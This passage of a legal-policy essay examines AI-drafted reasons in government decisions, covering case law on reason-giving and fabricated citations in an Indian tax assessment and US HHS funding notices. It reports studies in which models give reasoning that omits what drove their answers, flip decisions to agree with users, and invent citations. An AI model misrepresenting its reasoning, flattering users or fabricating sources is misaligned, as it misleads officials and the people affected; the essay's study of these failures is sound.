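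The Court applied the same principle to later explanations in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In 2017 the acting Secretary, Elaine Duke, ended a programme that protected from deportation many people who had come to the country as children. Nine months later, while the decision was under challenge, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo giving further reasons. The Court held that an agency in this position can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision. Nielsen chose not to make a new decision, and most of her reasons bore little relation to Duke's, so the Court did not consider them. According to FindLaw's summary, Duke's own memo failed because she had not considered important aspects of the problem.

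An agency whose decision is challenged might ask a model to "expand on" a short denial letter. With the whole file available, the model could easily add grounds that were not in the original. Anyone can catch this under *Regents* by comparing the two documents. The assistant should keep to the original grounds and tell the official that adding a ground requires a new decision.

Judges also examine whether the reasons make sense. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the federal road-safety agency had withdrawn a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts, partly because carmakers planned to fit automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court looked for a rational connection between the facts and the agency's decision. It found that the agency had never discussed requiring airbags alone and had given "no reasons at all" for rejecting that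 option.

Under *State Farm*, a court would fault a decision that jumps from the facts to the outcome or ignores an obvious alternative. But language models are good at supplying the connecting sentences, and a model asked to deal with the alternatives will probably list three and dismiss each in a line. Mashaw observes that courts have moved from requiring reasonable decisions to requiring that agencies demonstrate a reasoning process. That substitute made sense when an agency had to do a fair amount of reasoning to produce the demonstration, but a language model can now produce one without the agency doing that reasoning.

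### "Find the best rationale"

In March 2018, the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that this reason seemed contrived.

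Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in voting rights. His director of policy did not know why he wanted it, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get Homeland Security and an immigration office inside the Justice Department to request the data, but both attempts failed. Justice's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff contributed heavily to Justice's subsequent letter requesting the data. The Court sent the decision back, even though it considered the choice itself reasonable. The administration soon dropped the question.

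An official who chooses an outcome and then prompts a model for the strongest grounds is doing much the same as Ross's policy director. An official deciding an individual's claim is in a worse position in one respect. The claimant is entitled to a hearing from a person with an open mind, so the official may not start from the outcome, whereas the Court saw nothing improper in an agency head having a policy preference and asking staff lawyers to find support for it.

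But that claimant would rarely benefit from the census ruling. The Court repeated that judges should ordinarily consider only the existing record and the explanation the agency gave at the time, and may not reject a stated reason just because the agency had unstated ones too. In the census case, the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record and the trial court let the challengers gather further evidence, neither of which happens for a benefit denial. Justice Thomas, who disagreed with this part of the ruling, complained that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

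American courts therefore insist on genuine reasons but mostly decline to check whether they are genuine. This restraint has some merit. Government could not function if every claimant could cross-examine an official, and human reasons are not always candid either. Schauer describes the common view that judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards, so their opinions are closer to justifications than to accounts of how they decided. Caputo makes a similar point about agencies, that an official's explanation can hide the real ground for a denial, just as a model's could.

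Mashaw's practical lesson from *Overton Park* is that administrators who write down their reasons when they make a decision can normally avoid having to testify about them later. This was fair when writing reasons took some thought. With a drafting assistant, an official can get the same protection by entering a prompt and signing the output.

### Canada's demand for an answer

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies who were living there under false names. Canada's Registrar of Citizenship, relying on an analyst's report, cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' diplomats and employees. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada found the cancellation unreasonable because the Registrar had not addressed strong legal indications that the exception applied only to children whose parents had diplomatic immunity, which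 Vavilov's parents did not have.

The case now governs how Canadian judges review most official decisions. Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the outcome to the people it affects, and it is not enough that someone could justify it. Judges begin with those reasons and may not replace bad ones with better ones of their own. Officials must engage seriously with a person's central arguments and explain more when more is at stake, but they needn't write like judges or answer every point.

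Courts applying *Vavilov* are good at catching generic reasons. A model-written refusal that never mentions the applicant's main argument is vulnerable on review, however polished it is, as were the Chinook refusals in which visa officers had overlooked the applicant's evidence. But a refusal that answers every argument would probably survive, even if the official read none of them. An applicant could try to argue that "the decision-maker" must personally justify the decision, but the Registrar in *Vavilov* relied on someone else's report and lost for other reasons.

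### European and Australian duties

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state the reasons behind them. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. Both articles apply to the EU's own institutions, and national officials mostly owe this duty under national law. The EU Court of Justice has extended it to national officials where EU rights are at stake. In *Heylens* (1987), French authorities had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma. The Court held that they had to tell him why, either in the refusal or later at his request, so that he could judge whether there was any point in going to court.

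According to Brandes, the Court requires a clear and unequivocal account of the reasoning the institution followed. It treats missing or inadequate reasons as a defect even if the decision was lawful in substance. A vague, heavily hedged draft would fail this test, but a clear and unequivocal account of reasoning that nobody followed would pass unless other evidence showed it was false. Brandes found the same problem when designing automatic checks for decision records, since a complete but false record passed all of them.

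Australian law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes do. Where a statute requires written reasons, the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* requires the decision-maker to state what they found on each important factual question and to identify the evidence they relied on. This format helps anyone checking a model's draft to compare each finding with the file. If the draft finds that a worker accepted a pay cut and lists only the employer's statement as evidence, the checker can easily see that the finding is poorly supported.

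In *Yusuf* (2001), Australia's High Court said that if a tribunal leaves a matter out of its statement of reasons, a court may infer that the tribunal did not consider it material. The inference works because people tend to write down what they thought important. But a model drafting the statement can easily mention everything in the file, including a letter that the official overlooked, so the court has no omission from which to infer the mistake.

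Timing adds to the problem. Under Australia's main federal statute on judicial review, people often ask for reasons after the decision, and the official then has 28 days to provide them. An official who decided forty cases that week may remember little about this one, and will be tempted to give a model the file and the outcome and let it work out the findings. The resulting statement could meet every formal requirement, but Brandes points out that readers of a record written afterwards cannot rule out rationalisation, even when every word is true. A few lines the official wrote on the day would be better evidence than a polished statement written three weeks later.

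### Long reasons and boilerplate

Justice Black dissented in *Chenery* because he thought the Court was merely making the SEC use more words. He warned that courts can bog agencies down "in a quagmire of minutiae" by insisting on detailed findings. The outcome partly supports his view, because the SEC rewrote its rationale and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947.

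The problem is worse when agencies make general rules. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but in 1968 a federal appeals court warned against reading this too literally, and judges have since sent many rules back for inadequate explanation. Caputo cites a recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles, which changed one number but took three years and a 200-page statement. Mashaw, who defends reason-giving more warmly than most, concedes that courts' demands can seriously impede regulation.

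Officials who have thousands of small decisions to explain tend to fall back on boilerplate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content. Brandes examined one such statement from each of 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small and platforms are not public authorities, but they face the same pressure to use boilerplate as a benefits office with a backlog.

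Drafting assistants let officials write long reasons with little effort, but those reasons take just as long to read. An agency could attach ten pages to every denial, and the worker would have to find the sentence that matters before the deadline to appeal.

Dissenting in a 1972 case about a university that would not say why it had let a teacher go, Justice Marshall wrote that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." This somewhat understates the work of putting a reason into a form that will survive in court. But the law seldom requires reasons to be long. *Goldberg* does not require a full opinion, and the EU's courts accept reasons that cover the main issues. The European Ombudsman's code of good administrative behaviour even lets EU officials send standard reasons when many people receive similar decisions, as long as they give individual reasons to anyone who asks.

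So the objection supports keeping reasons short, but it is only a weak argument against giving true ones. In the pay-cut case, the worker needs perhaps four sentences, giving the rule, the fact that decided the claim, the evidence for that fact, and why their main argument failed. An official who knows why the claim failed can dictate these in a minute or two, and a model can then tidy or translate them, but an official who can't dictate them should reread the file.

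## Whether a model-written text can state the official's reasons

An official who can dictate the reasons for a denial clearly has some. Often, though, the official will give a model the file and an outcome, then read the model's draft. The resulting statement may still give the official's own reasons, even though the official did not write it. Judges sign opinions drafted by their clerks, ministers sign letters drafted by their staff, and few people conclude that the reasons belong to whoever drafted them.

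### Signing other people's words

Having clerks draft judicial opinions is defensible because the wording and the reasons can come from different people. A judge might tell a clerk how a case should come out and why, read the draft, strike out a paragraph that goes too far, and ask what the record shows about a disputed date. The judge could then explain the whole opinion, even if the clerk wrote most of it.

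American courts have examined the limits on adopting someone else's text mostly in cases where the winning side's lawyer, who is not neutral, wrote it. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman claimed that a North Carolina city had turned her down for a job because of her sex. The trial judge decided in her favour, set out his essential findings in a short memorandum, and asked her lawyer to write more detailed findings consistent with it. The city responded to the lawyer's draft at length, and the judge's final version differed considerably from the draft. An appeals court still objected to the procedure and scrutinised the findings more closely because of it.

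The US Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court. It criticised judges who copy findings drafted by the winning side word for word, and noted that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate in such drafts. But it held that even copied findings are the judge's own, and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. In this case it saw no reason to doubt that the findings represented "the judge's own considered conclusions".

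An official could follow much the same procedure with a model by deciding the claim, writing down the essential findings, having the model expand them, and correcting the result. It is harder to give the affected person the chance to respond that the city had, because that person rarely sees a draft.

Adopting a text does not make its reasons the judge's own if the judge has not read it. *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), published in the online law journal LLRX, collects rulings on judges who copied. In one, an appeals court cancelled an injunction because the trial judge had not read the findings he issued as his own. In *Andre v. Bendix* (1985), the judge had copied about 54 of the 55 pages of one side's brief, spelling mistakes included, but had also made some 94 changes. The appeals court was therefore certain that he had read the text, and went on to consider whether the findings were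 adequate.

Adopting a draft also does little to help if the judge never told the drafter why one side should win. In *Clifford v. Klein* (1983), a Maine judge asked the winner's lawyer to write findings without telling the lawyer the reasons for the decision. The evidence was long and partly conflicting. Maine's highest court thought it very unlikely that the lawyer saw the testimony exactly as the judge had, so it sent the case back for proper findings. An official who types "deny this claim and give reasons" puts the model in the same position as that lawyer.

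Copying can also conceal which argument persuaded the decision-maker. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a judge had accepted the reasons in one side's briefs, and the appeals court complained that the judge had not revealed which arguments were persuasive. A model's draft that lists six grounds has the same defect if the official relied on only one of them.

Canada's Supreme Court set out a more general test in *Cojocaru* (2013). It accepted judicial copying as a long-standing practice, but said that a court can set a judgment aside if the copying would lead a reasonable person to conclude that the judge did not put their mind to the issues and decide them independently.

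These cases concern judges who adopted partisan drafts. A model has no client, which should make its drafts safer to adopt unless an official asks it for the strongest case for denial. But the judges' copying left clues, such as misspellings and references to numbered facts that did not appear in the decision, and a model's draft would contain few of these. A tool that stores the official's instructions and edits could supply better evidence. Brandes cites Jennifer Cobbe's suggestion that the law may need some way for decision-makers to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output. A record of the findings the official gave the model before it wrote anything would be fairly convincing. A count of edits would be poor evidence, since the edits could be trivial.

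### What changes when a model writes the draft

The comparison with staff is weak partly because, as Illingworth observed, a minister can question and discipline a civil servant, but doing either to a model means little. If asked why a letter discounts the employer's evidence, a civil servant who weighed that evidence can explain, and one who never opened the attachment may admit it. A model's answer is new text that may not describe what shaped the draft.

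If the worker in the Colorado pay-cut case appeals eight months later, the caseworker may remember the claim or have notes on it. A drafting assistant may keep nothing from the session, and the agency may have replaced the model by then. A model can reread the whole file in seconds, which no caseworker can do, but this gives the agency a second opinion on the claim rather than an account of how the assistant reached the first one.

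The most important difference between a clerk and a model is probably fluency. A clerk who can't justify a judgment in writing will usually tell the judge, while a model asked to draft a denial will usually write one even when the reasons don't support it.

In a small example from *Judge AI*, GPT-4o decided a mock appeal against a war crimes conviction. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction in every run. When told to decide the same version as a legal realist, a judge who gives weight to the moral and practical consequences of a ruling, it upheld the conviction again and added passages about the realities of modern warfare. It upheld the conviction under all five judicial philosophies tested, although it had predicted that judges with those philosophies would disagree with one another. Perhaps the precedent was simply strong.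 But the model's reasons changed with the instruction while the outcome stayed the same, so the new reasons are poor evidence of what determined the outcome.

### How well models decide legal questions

This would matter less if models decided cases better than people, and on some questions they seem to. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. In the test, a passenger had suffered terrible injuries in a car accident, and a court had valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. The judges had to choose between Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which had no cap.

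The researchers varied the state where the court sat, the state where the accident happened, and which side attracted more sympathy. GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times. It followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 52% of their decisions. Many judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%.

The judges had only 50 minutes, and some of their apparent errors may have been uses of discretion. Posner and Saran accept this possibility for the South Dakota versions, where the law was a flexible standard. The materials already included findings of fact, which is a more important limit for officials. Establishing the facts is often the hard part of benefits work, and the models that Afane and colleagues tested rarely detected when facts were missing. So the result is good evidence that a model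 can apply a clear rule to settled facts, but not that a model should settle the facts.

On hard legal questions, however, the quality of advocacy can affect which side a model favours. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 model set-ups as judges in the 15 cases on which real appeal judges had split. Four models wrote the arguments, and three of them also served as judges. The facts and law stayed the same, so if the quality of advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. The stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

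They then reran some of the trials with the two sides in the opposite order. The order should not affect a ruling, but reversing it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, and in 11% to 18% even for the large commercial models.

It is less clear that the models were too easy to persuade, because a fair decision-maker must be open to argument and the experiment had no human judges for comparison. People also find these arguments hard to rank. Two law graduates agreed on the better one in only 100 of 180 pairs. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

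Suttle and Lillis ran a follow-up test that is especially relevant to officials who argue with their drafting assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its higher-reasoning setting, first decided each case without being given any argument. When they started afresh and included an argument for the other side, the model changed its decision in 11% of trials. When they instead showed it its own earlier answer and presented the same argument as a user's reply, it changed its decision in 55%. They attribute the difference to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user that models pick up in training. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in fewer than 20% of trials either way, so not every model does this. Still, an official who objects to a draft and immediately gets a well-argued revision should not take it as confirmation that the objection was right.

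### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An official who reads it may still not learn how the model reached its recommendation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts such an explanation as faithful only if it identifies every factor that causally affected the answer and correctly describes how those factors worked together. It warns that a model may produce plausible legal reasoning that masks a bias from its training data.

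A common way to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer is to slip a hint into the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier research in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, although they were more faithful than models not trained to reason. An official who writes "looks like a denial to me" at the top of a prompt has given the model such a hint, and may get back an analysis that agrees and appears independent.

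According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. But a model can also keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. If that happens mostly with easy questions, this reasoning would be least informative in routine cases, which make up most of an agency's work.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments closest to an official's work. They had seven models decide on job candidates, loans and university admissions, and changed one detail at a time. In one test, they altered a single sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the change flipped the decision, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion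 as a factor. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

The effects were small, and the models often mentioned a detail that had influenced them. But a difference of 3.7 points would affect thousands of people in a large benefits programme, and nobody could find it by reading the letters one at a time, because each would contain a plausible reason about debt.

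Human reasons can also leave out what influenced a decision. In the experiment that *Judge AI* replicated, federal judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant, yet none of the 31 mentioned sympathy in their reasons. When the experimenters asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, sympathy affected its answers too, and again went unmentioned. Candour is therefore a poor defence of human reasons. A better one is that the law gives the official a duty to decide and that somebody can hold them to it. A supervisor or an appeal body can question the official, who can then reconsider and change the decision.

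### A test for an accountable reason

Guidance on AI in government often requires that a person remain responsible. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) says that a named person should answer for each decision to which a model contributed, and may not pass that responsibility to the model. The principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) are for policymaking, but this requirement carries over easily to individual cases.

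Naming a responsible official doesn't go far enough for binding decisions, because they normally have one already. Caputo distinguishes who is responsible for a government decision from the reasons and evidence behind it, and outsiders need to know both. A name at the bottom of the letter shows only who is responsible.

A stricter test applies to each ground in the letter. A ground is an accountable reason if a named official could:

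- state it without help from the model or the draft;
- point to its basis in the record; and
- defend it when somebody questions it.

Suppose the draft in the pay-cut case denies the claim because the worker "accepted the new terms". An official who skimmed the letter may be unable to name this ground. One who read it properly can name it, but may find on checking that only the employer's word supports it. Another official might say the cut was reasonable and point to the employer's budget problems, but be unable to tell a supervisor why $25 an hour is reasonable when the local rate is $32 to $38.

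"Without help" should still allow the official to consult the file and their own notes. The test applies when they sign, not a year later. It excludes some sound intuitions, since an experienced adjudicator may sense, sometimes correctly, that a witness is lying without being able to explain why. Such intuitions are excluded because the affected person cannot respond to a hunch.

A ground can also be the official's reason if someone else thought of it first. Judges get most of their best points from lawyers. If a model flags that a claim arrived late, and the official checks the date, considers whether there was a good excuse and concludes that the claim fails, lateness is the official's reason.

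However, an official who has already decided to deny the claim could learn the model's ground, find the page that supports it, and defend it ably to a supervisor. That ground would pass the test on all three counts and still be a post hoc rationalisation. Questioning the official afterwards cannot reliably detect this, so the official needs to record their own grounds before the model generates any.

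### What the assistant should do

The assistant should therefore ask the official for findings and grounds before it writes reasons. A short question is enough, such as "What did you find on the disputed points, and what decided the claim?" The trial judge in *Anderson* gave the lawyer this information in his memorandum, but the judge in *Clifford* did not. If the official has no answer yet, the assistant can still help by setting out the evidence on each disputed point.

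The model should mark any ground it has added. If the official denied the claim because the worker accepted the cut, and the model also finds the late filing, it should put the late filing in a note outside the finished paragraph, with the relevant date and page, so the official can consider it or delete it. The same goes for supporting detail. "The employer's account was more credible" is a finding, and the model should not insert it merely because the paragraph reads better with it.

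A model can make either outcome sound right, so before the official settles on one, the assistant should also give the best case for the other in two or three sentences that refer to the evidence. In the pay-cut case, the assistant might point out that the new wage was $7 below the bottom of the local range and that the worker left within a week. When there is no respectable case for the other outcome, the assistant should say so, because an invented argument would waste the official's time and make the real ones easier to ignore.

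Finally, the assistant should make clear which facts are missing from the file. The procedure that worked best for Afane and colleagues compares each legal requirement with the facts in the file and lists the requirements that the facts don't support. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, describes a related precaution of letting the model base its justification only on provisions and facts it has already extracted. A draft written this way would include a line such as "The file does not show whether the worker objected." A smoother draft might instead include "the worker continued in the role under the revised terms", which is true for only a few days and hides the missing fact.

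Denial letters often begin with a stock phrase about the official's own thinking, such as "I have carefully considered all the evidence". The model cannot verify this, so it should leave such a sentence out unless the official supplies it.

### The cost to competent officials

An adjudicator with 17 years' experience may find these questions insulting, because she already knows why the claim fails and only wanted a letter. If she has 40 claims to decide this week and the questions take two minutes per claim, she loses 80 minutes, and the people at the back of the queue wait longer. Officials who resent the questions will also paste the same answer into the box every time. The agency would then have a file full of apparent reasons that nobody thought about, which might be worse than having none.

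An assistant with a vague instruction to "challenge the user" would probably ask a lot of bad questions. Afane and colleagues found that detailed instructions, including explicit guidance to hold back when information was missing, made models withhold decisions in clear cases too. They also cite research on simulated medical consultations, in which models' diagnoses were 11% less accurate when they were prompted to ask questions than when they answered immediately. In another study they cite, models that could solve fully specified logic and maths problems picked the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time when a fact was missing.

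This is a good argument against indiscriminate questioning but a weaker one against asking for grounds. The model can't write an accurate letter without the reason the claim failed, and an official who knows the reason can give it in a sentence or two. If she has already typed "denied, filed three weeks late, no excuse offered", the assistant should check the date and write the letter. It should ask further questions only if the checklist shows that a required fact is missing or the letter would need a ground she hasn't given. An official who has an outcome but no grounds loses the most time, but she spends it deciding the claim.

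The assistant can also ask fewer questions when less is at stake. A decision that gives the claimant everything they asked for needs little explanation, unless it harms someone else, such as the neighbour of a building site. Agencies could record how often each question leads an official to change a finding or seek more evidence, and drop the questions that almost never do.

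## Facts and citations that are not in the file

An official who gives a drafting assistant honest grounds for a decision can still end up signing a bad letter, because the assistant may add incorrect facts or authorities. Courts in India and the United States have already dealt with official documents that cited judgments or studies nobody could find, although both courts based their decisions mainly on other defects.

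### What it takes to support a finding

The record supports a finding if the material before the official would allow a reasonable person to reach it. American courts call this "substantial evidence". Since *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), they have had to consider the evidence against a finding as well as for it. A supported finding can still be wrong, and two careful officials can reach opposite supported findings on the same file.

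A draft can fall short in three ways:

- **Invented source:** the draft cites a case, study or document that does not exist.
- **Misused source:** the source exists but does not support the sentence that cites it.
- **Ignored evidence:** the file contains something that counts against the finding, and the draft does not deal with it.

The term "fabricated citation" covers both invented and misused sources. An official can catch an invented source by looking it up, but has to read a misused one to see the problem. Ignored evidence is the hardest to catch, because the draft doesn't mention it.

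Models can also invent facts about a person, as in a Canadian immigration refusal that included made-up job duties. Even a true fact can be a problem if it comes from outside the file. Suppose the file in the Colorado pay-cut case did not give the local rate for the job, and the model supplied "$32 to $38 an hour" from its training data. The figure might be right, but the employer would have had no chance to dispute it. In formal American hearings, officials may rely on some facts not in evidence, but the *Administrative Procedure Act* entitles a party who asks in time to a chance to show that such a fact is wrong. The assistant should therefore mark any fact it did not get from the file.

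### Three judgments that did not exist

KMG Wires, an Indian company, declared income of ₹3.09 crore (30.9 million rupees) for the 2023–24 assessment year. In March 2025 the National Faceless Assessment Centre, which assesses tax returns online without meeting the taxpayer, put its income at ₹27.91 crore. The Bombay High Court cancelled the assessment in October 2025. *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the court's order in full.

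Most of the increase, ₹22.66 crore, came from loans that the company's directors had made to it. The assessing officer treated the peak balance of these loans as income, and counted the balance at the start of the year towards that peak. The officer cited three judgments for doing so, but none of them existed. According to the company's lawyer, several High Courts, including Bombay's, had ruled that the opening balance should not count.

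The other ₹2.16 crore was for purchases from a metal supplier. The tax office sent the supplier a notice about them on 4 March and asked for an answer by the next day. The supplier replied on 8 March with about 100 pages, confirming the sales and enclosing invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. The officer issued the assessment on 27 March, wrongly stating that the supplier had not replied and disallowing the purchases mainly for that reason.

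Tax office staff had visited the supplier's address and found no such business operating there, and a security guard told them that copper work had gone on there about a year and a half earlier. So the officer may have been right to doubt the purchases. But the supplier's papers were important contrary evidence, and the tax office later apologised for overlooking them. It also admitted that the citations were an error, said it had issued a correction, and argued that the addition for the loans was still right.

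The judges observed that people tend to rely heavily on AI results, and warned officials with quasi-judicial functions to verify them before use. However, they cited no evidence in their order that the officer had used AI. They said the tax office had to show where the judgments had come from.

The court cancelled the assessment for breach of natural justice, the rules that guarantee a fair hearing. The officer had disallowed the purchases without considering the supplier's reply, and had never warned the company about the addition for the loans or shown it the calculation. Those failures would have been enough even if all three judgments had been real. If the citations had been the only defect, the outcome would have been less clear. The tax office could have argued that its correction solved the problem, and the court might have told the company to continue with the ordinary appeal it had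 already filed.

The judges expressed no view on how much tax the company owed. They sent the case back for a fresh assessment, with a personal hearing and at least seven days for the company to respond to any judgments the officer planned to rely on. Showing the company those judgments in advance takes little effort and guards against invented authorities, because a taxpayer facing a large bill has a strong reason to look them up.

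### Seven citations for "body literacy"

The US Congress funds programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy in two tiers. Three quarters of the grant money must go to replicating programmes that have been "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest pays for developing and testing new ones. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published funding notices that required applicants in both tiers to teach abstinence and promote "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how a healthy body functions.

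In *Hennepin County v. HHS*, two counties and two non-profit organisations sued over the funding notices. The court treated the notices as final, although they did not decide any one applicant's case, because they disqualified applicants whose programmes did not fit the new requirements. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) quotes a declaration from Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had checked the seven articles that HHS cited. Two appeared to be completely made up. Another three were not in the journals HHS named, although their titles resembled those of articles in different journals.

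The plaintiffs' brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), argues that the real articles would not have helped HHS either. HHS had cited one on adolescents' sexual decisions, but it analysed rates of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners. HHS had also cited a review of family planning methods based on fertility awareness to support the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. The plaintiffs asked the court to infer that HHS had probably used AI to draft the notices. According to the *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), HHS did not defend the citations.

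Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations." He inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors but did not find it proved, and the opinion cites no evidence about how HHS wrote the notices. His view of the citations was also provisional, because he relied on a declaration from the plaintiffs' side at an early stage of the case.

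The policy would probably have failed even if HHS had deleted all seven citations, which take up only a few lines of the 61-page opinion. The court found the policy probably unlawful for broader reasons. Some of its key terms were too vague for applicants to follow, HHS had given no evidence for requiring abstinence teaching in all cases, and HHS had not acknowledged how far it was departing from its earlier policy. HHS had itself noted a "near absence" of body literacy education standards in the country, so it was hard to see how any such programme could already have been proven effective.

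At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all of the teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy. As in *Chenery*, the court would not consider a point that came from the lawyer rather than the agency.

Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from implementing the policy while the case continues. He did not restore the grants HHS had already cancelled, because it was uncertain whether his court had the power to do so. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker shows the two sides arguing in September 2026 over a motion to hold the funds, and lists no appeal.

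Neither court decided whether a fabricated citation by itself makes a decision unlawful. Ordinary principles would often settle the question. If a necessary finding rests only on an invented study, no evidence supports it. If the file contains ample evidence for the finding anyway, a court could reasonably let the decision stand, though it would have good reason to read the rest of the decision more sceptically.

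### Why inventions appear where support is missing

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that the false citations in the HHS notices appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none existed. Seven citations are too few to establish a pattern, but there is good reason to expect one.

A language model produces text that fits its context, so if an official asks for a paragraph with supporting references, it will include authors, titles, journals and years. The references are often real when the point is well studied, because the model may have seen the relevant article in training or be able to find it. But if no such article exists, a model that does not check may make up a plausible reference, because that also fits the paragraph. The models that Afane and colleagues tested did much the same when facts were missing.

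The law adds to the problem because officials ask for supporting sources where the law requires them, even when none exist. An official who wants to put an untested programme into a tier reserved for proven ones needs studies, and an officer who wants to count an opening balance that the courts have said not to count needs judgments.

The invented citations that get discovered may also be unrepresentative. Opposing lawyers check citations on disputed points most carefully, so invented ones in uncontroversial paragraphs could be common without anyone noticing.

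An invented citation does more harm than a blank because a blank lets the official see that evidence is missing. If a draft of the HHS notices had contained the words "no study found showing that body literacy programmes reduce teenage pregnancy", HHS would have had a clear warning that the requirement did not belong in the tier for proven programmes. If there is a footnote there instead, the official, the supervisor and the appeal body may all assume that somebody has already checked the evidence.

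The affected person then has to do the checking. KMG Wires and the American counties had lawyers who could look up every reference. Someone who has just lost unemployment benefit probably has no lawyer, and may decide not to appeal because three judgments seem to be against them.

### Linking each finding to its source

The assistant should therefore attach to every finding a link to the page that supports it, a practice known as source-linking. The link should lead to a page or paragraph, since a link to a 100-page reply leaves the official with most of the work. The *KMG Wires* assessment shows how different sentences need different kinds of support:

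| Sentence in the draft | What the assistant should attach |
|---|---|
| The supplier confirmed the sales. | The page of the supplier's reply that confirms them |
| The supplier did not reply. | Which folders the assistant searched, and when |
| The opening balance counts towards the peak. | The passage from a judgment, with its paragraph number, or a visible gap |
| The peak balance was ₹22.66 crore. | The calculation, with links to the loan accounts |

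The sentence about the missing reply needs special care. No page can prove that something is absent from the file, so the finding is only as reliable as the search behind it. Officials routinely write such findings ("the claimant provided no evidence of…"), which often decide the case.

The assistant should also list any documents in the file that the draft does not deal with, because links from the draft to the file cannot show what the draft leaves out. In *KMG Wires*, the list would have included "Supplier's reply, 8 March, about 100 pages". Most documents on such a list will be irrelevant, and the official can dismiss them at a glance.

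When an assistant cites a judgment or statute, it should open the text and quote the words it relies on, because summaries can be wrong. According to the summary at the top of the page that reproduces the *KMG Wires* order, citing fake case law "renders the order invalid", but the judges did not say this. A model that read only the summary would give an official a real case, with a working link, for a rule the case does not contain.

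When the assistant finds no support for a statement, it should leave a gap that is hard to miss, such as "[No judgment found that allows the opening balance to count.]" It should not cover the gap with vaguer wording like "it is well established that" or "research suggests", which is in one respect worse than an invented citation because it gives the reader nothing to look up.

The assistant should also tell the official what it has not checked. For example, it could write, "I opened all three judgments but did not check whether later courts overruled them. I could not read the scanned pages 40 to 52." The official can read this in a few seconds and know where to look. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is nearly useless by comparison, because it is the same on every draft.

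Following the links takes the official time, even though producing them doesn't, and an official who opens every link in a permit with sixty findings will issue very few permits. Most of those findings, such as the address of the site, will be undisputed. It makes more sense to open the links for the findings that decide the outcome or that the affected person contests, and in the pay-cut case there might be two of those.

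A bad citation can do harm even when the outcome is right. Looking up the three judgments would have taken a few minutes. Because nobody did, or nobody acted on the result, the tax office had to defend the assessment in the High Court, and the judges gave it until 31 December 2025, nine months after the original assessment, to redo the work. The tax office argued roughly, as some officials would, that the citations did little harm because it was right about the loans, and it may yet turn out to be correct about the tax.

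### What better models and retrieval can fix

Invented sources should become rare. Many drafting tools now use retrieval: they search a database and give the model the text they find before it writes. An agency can also already run a simple program that looks up every citation and flags the ones it can't find. It will wrongly flag some real sources, such as unpublished rulings, but it would probably have flagged all three judgments in *KMG Wires*.

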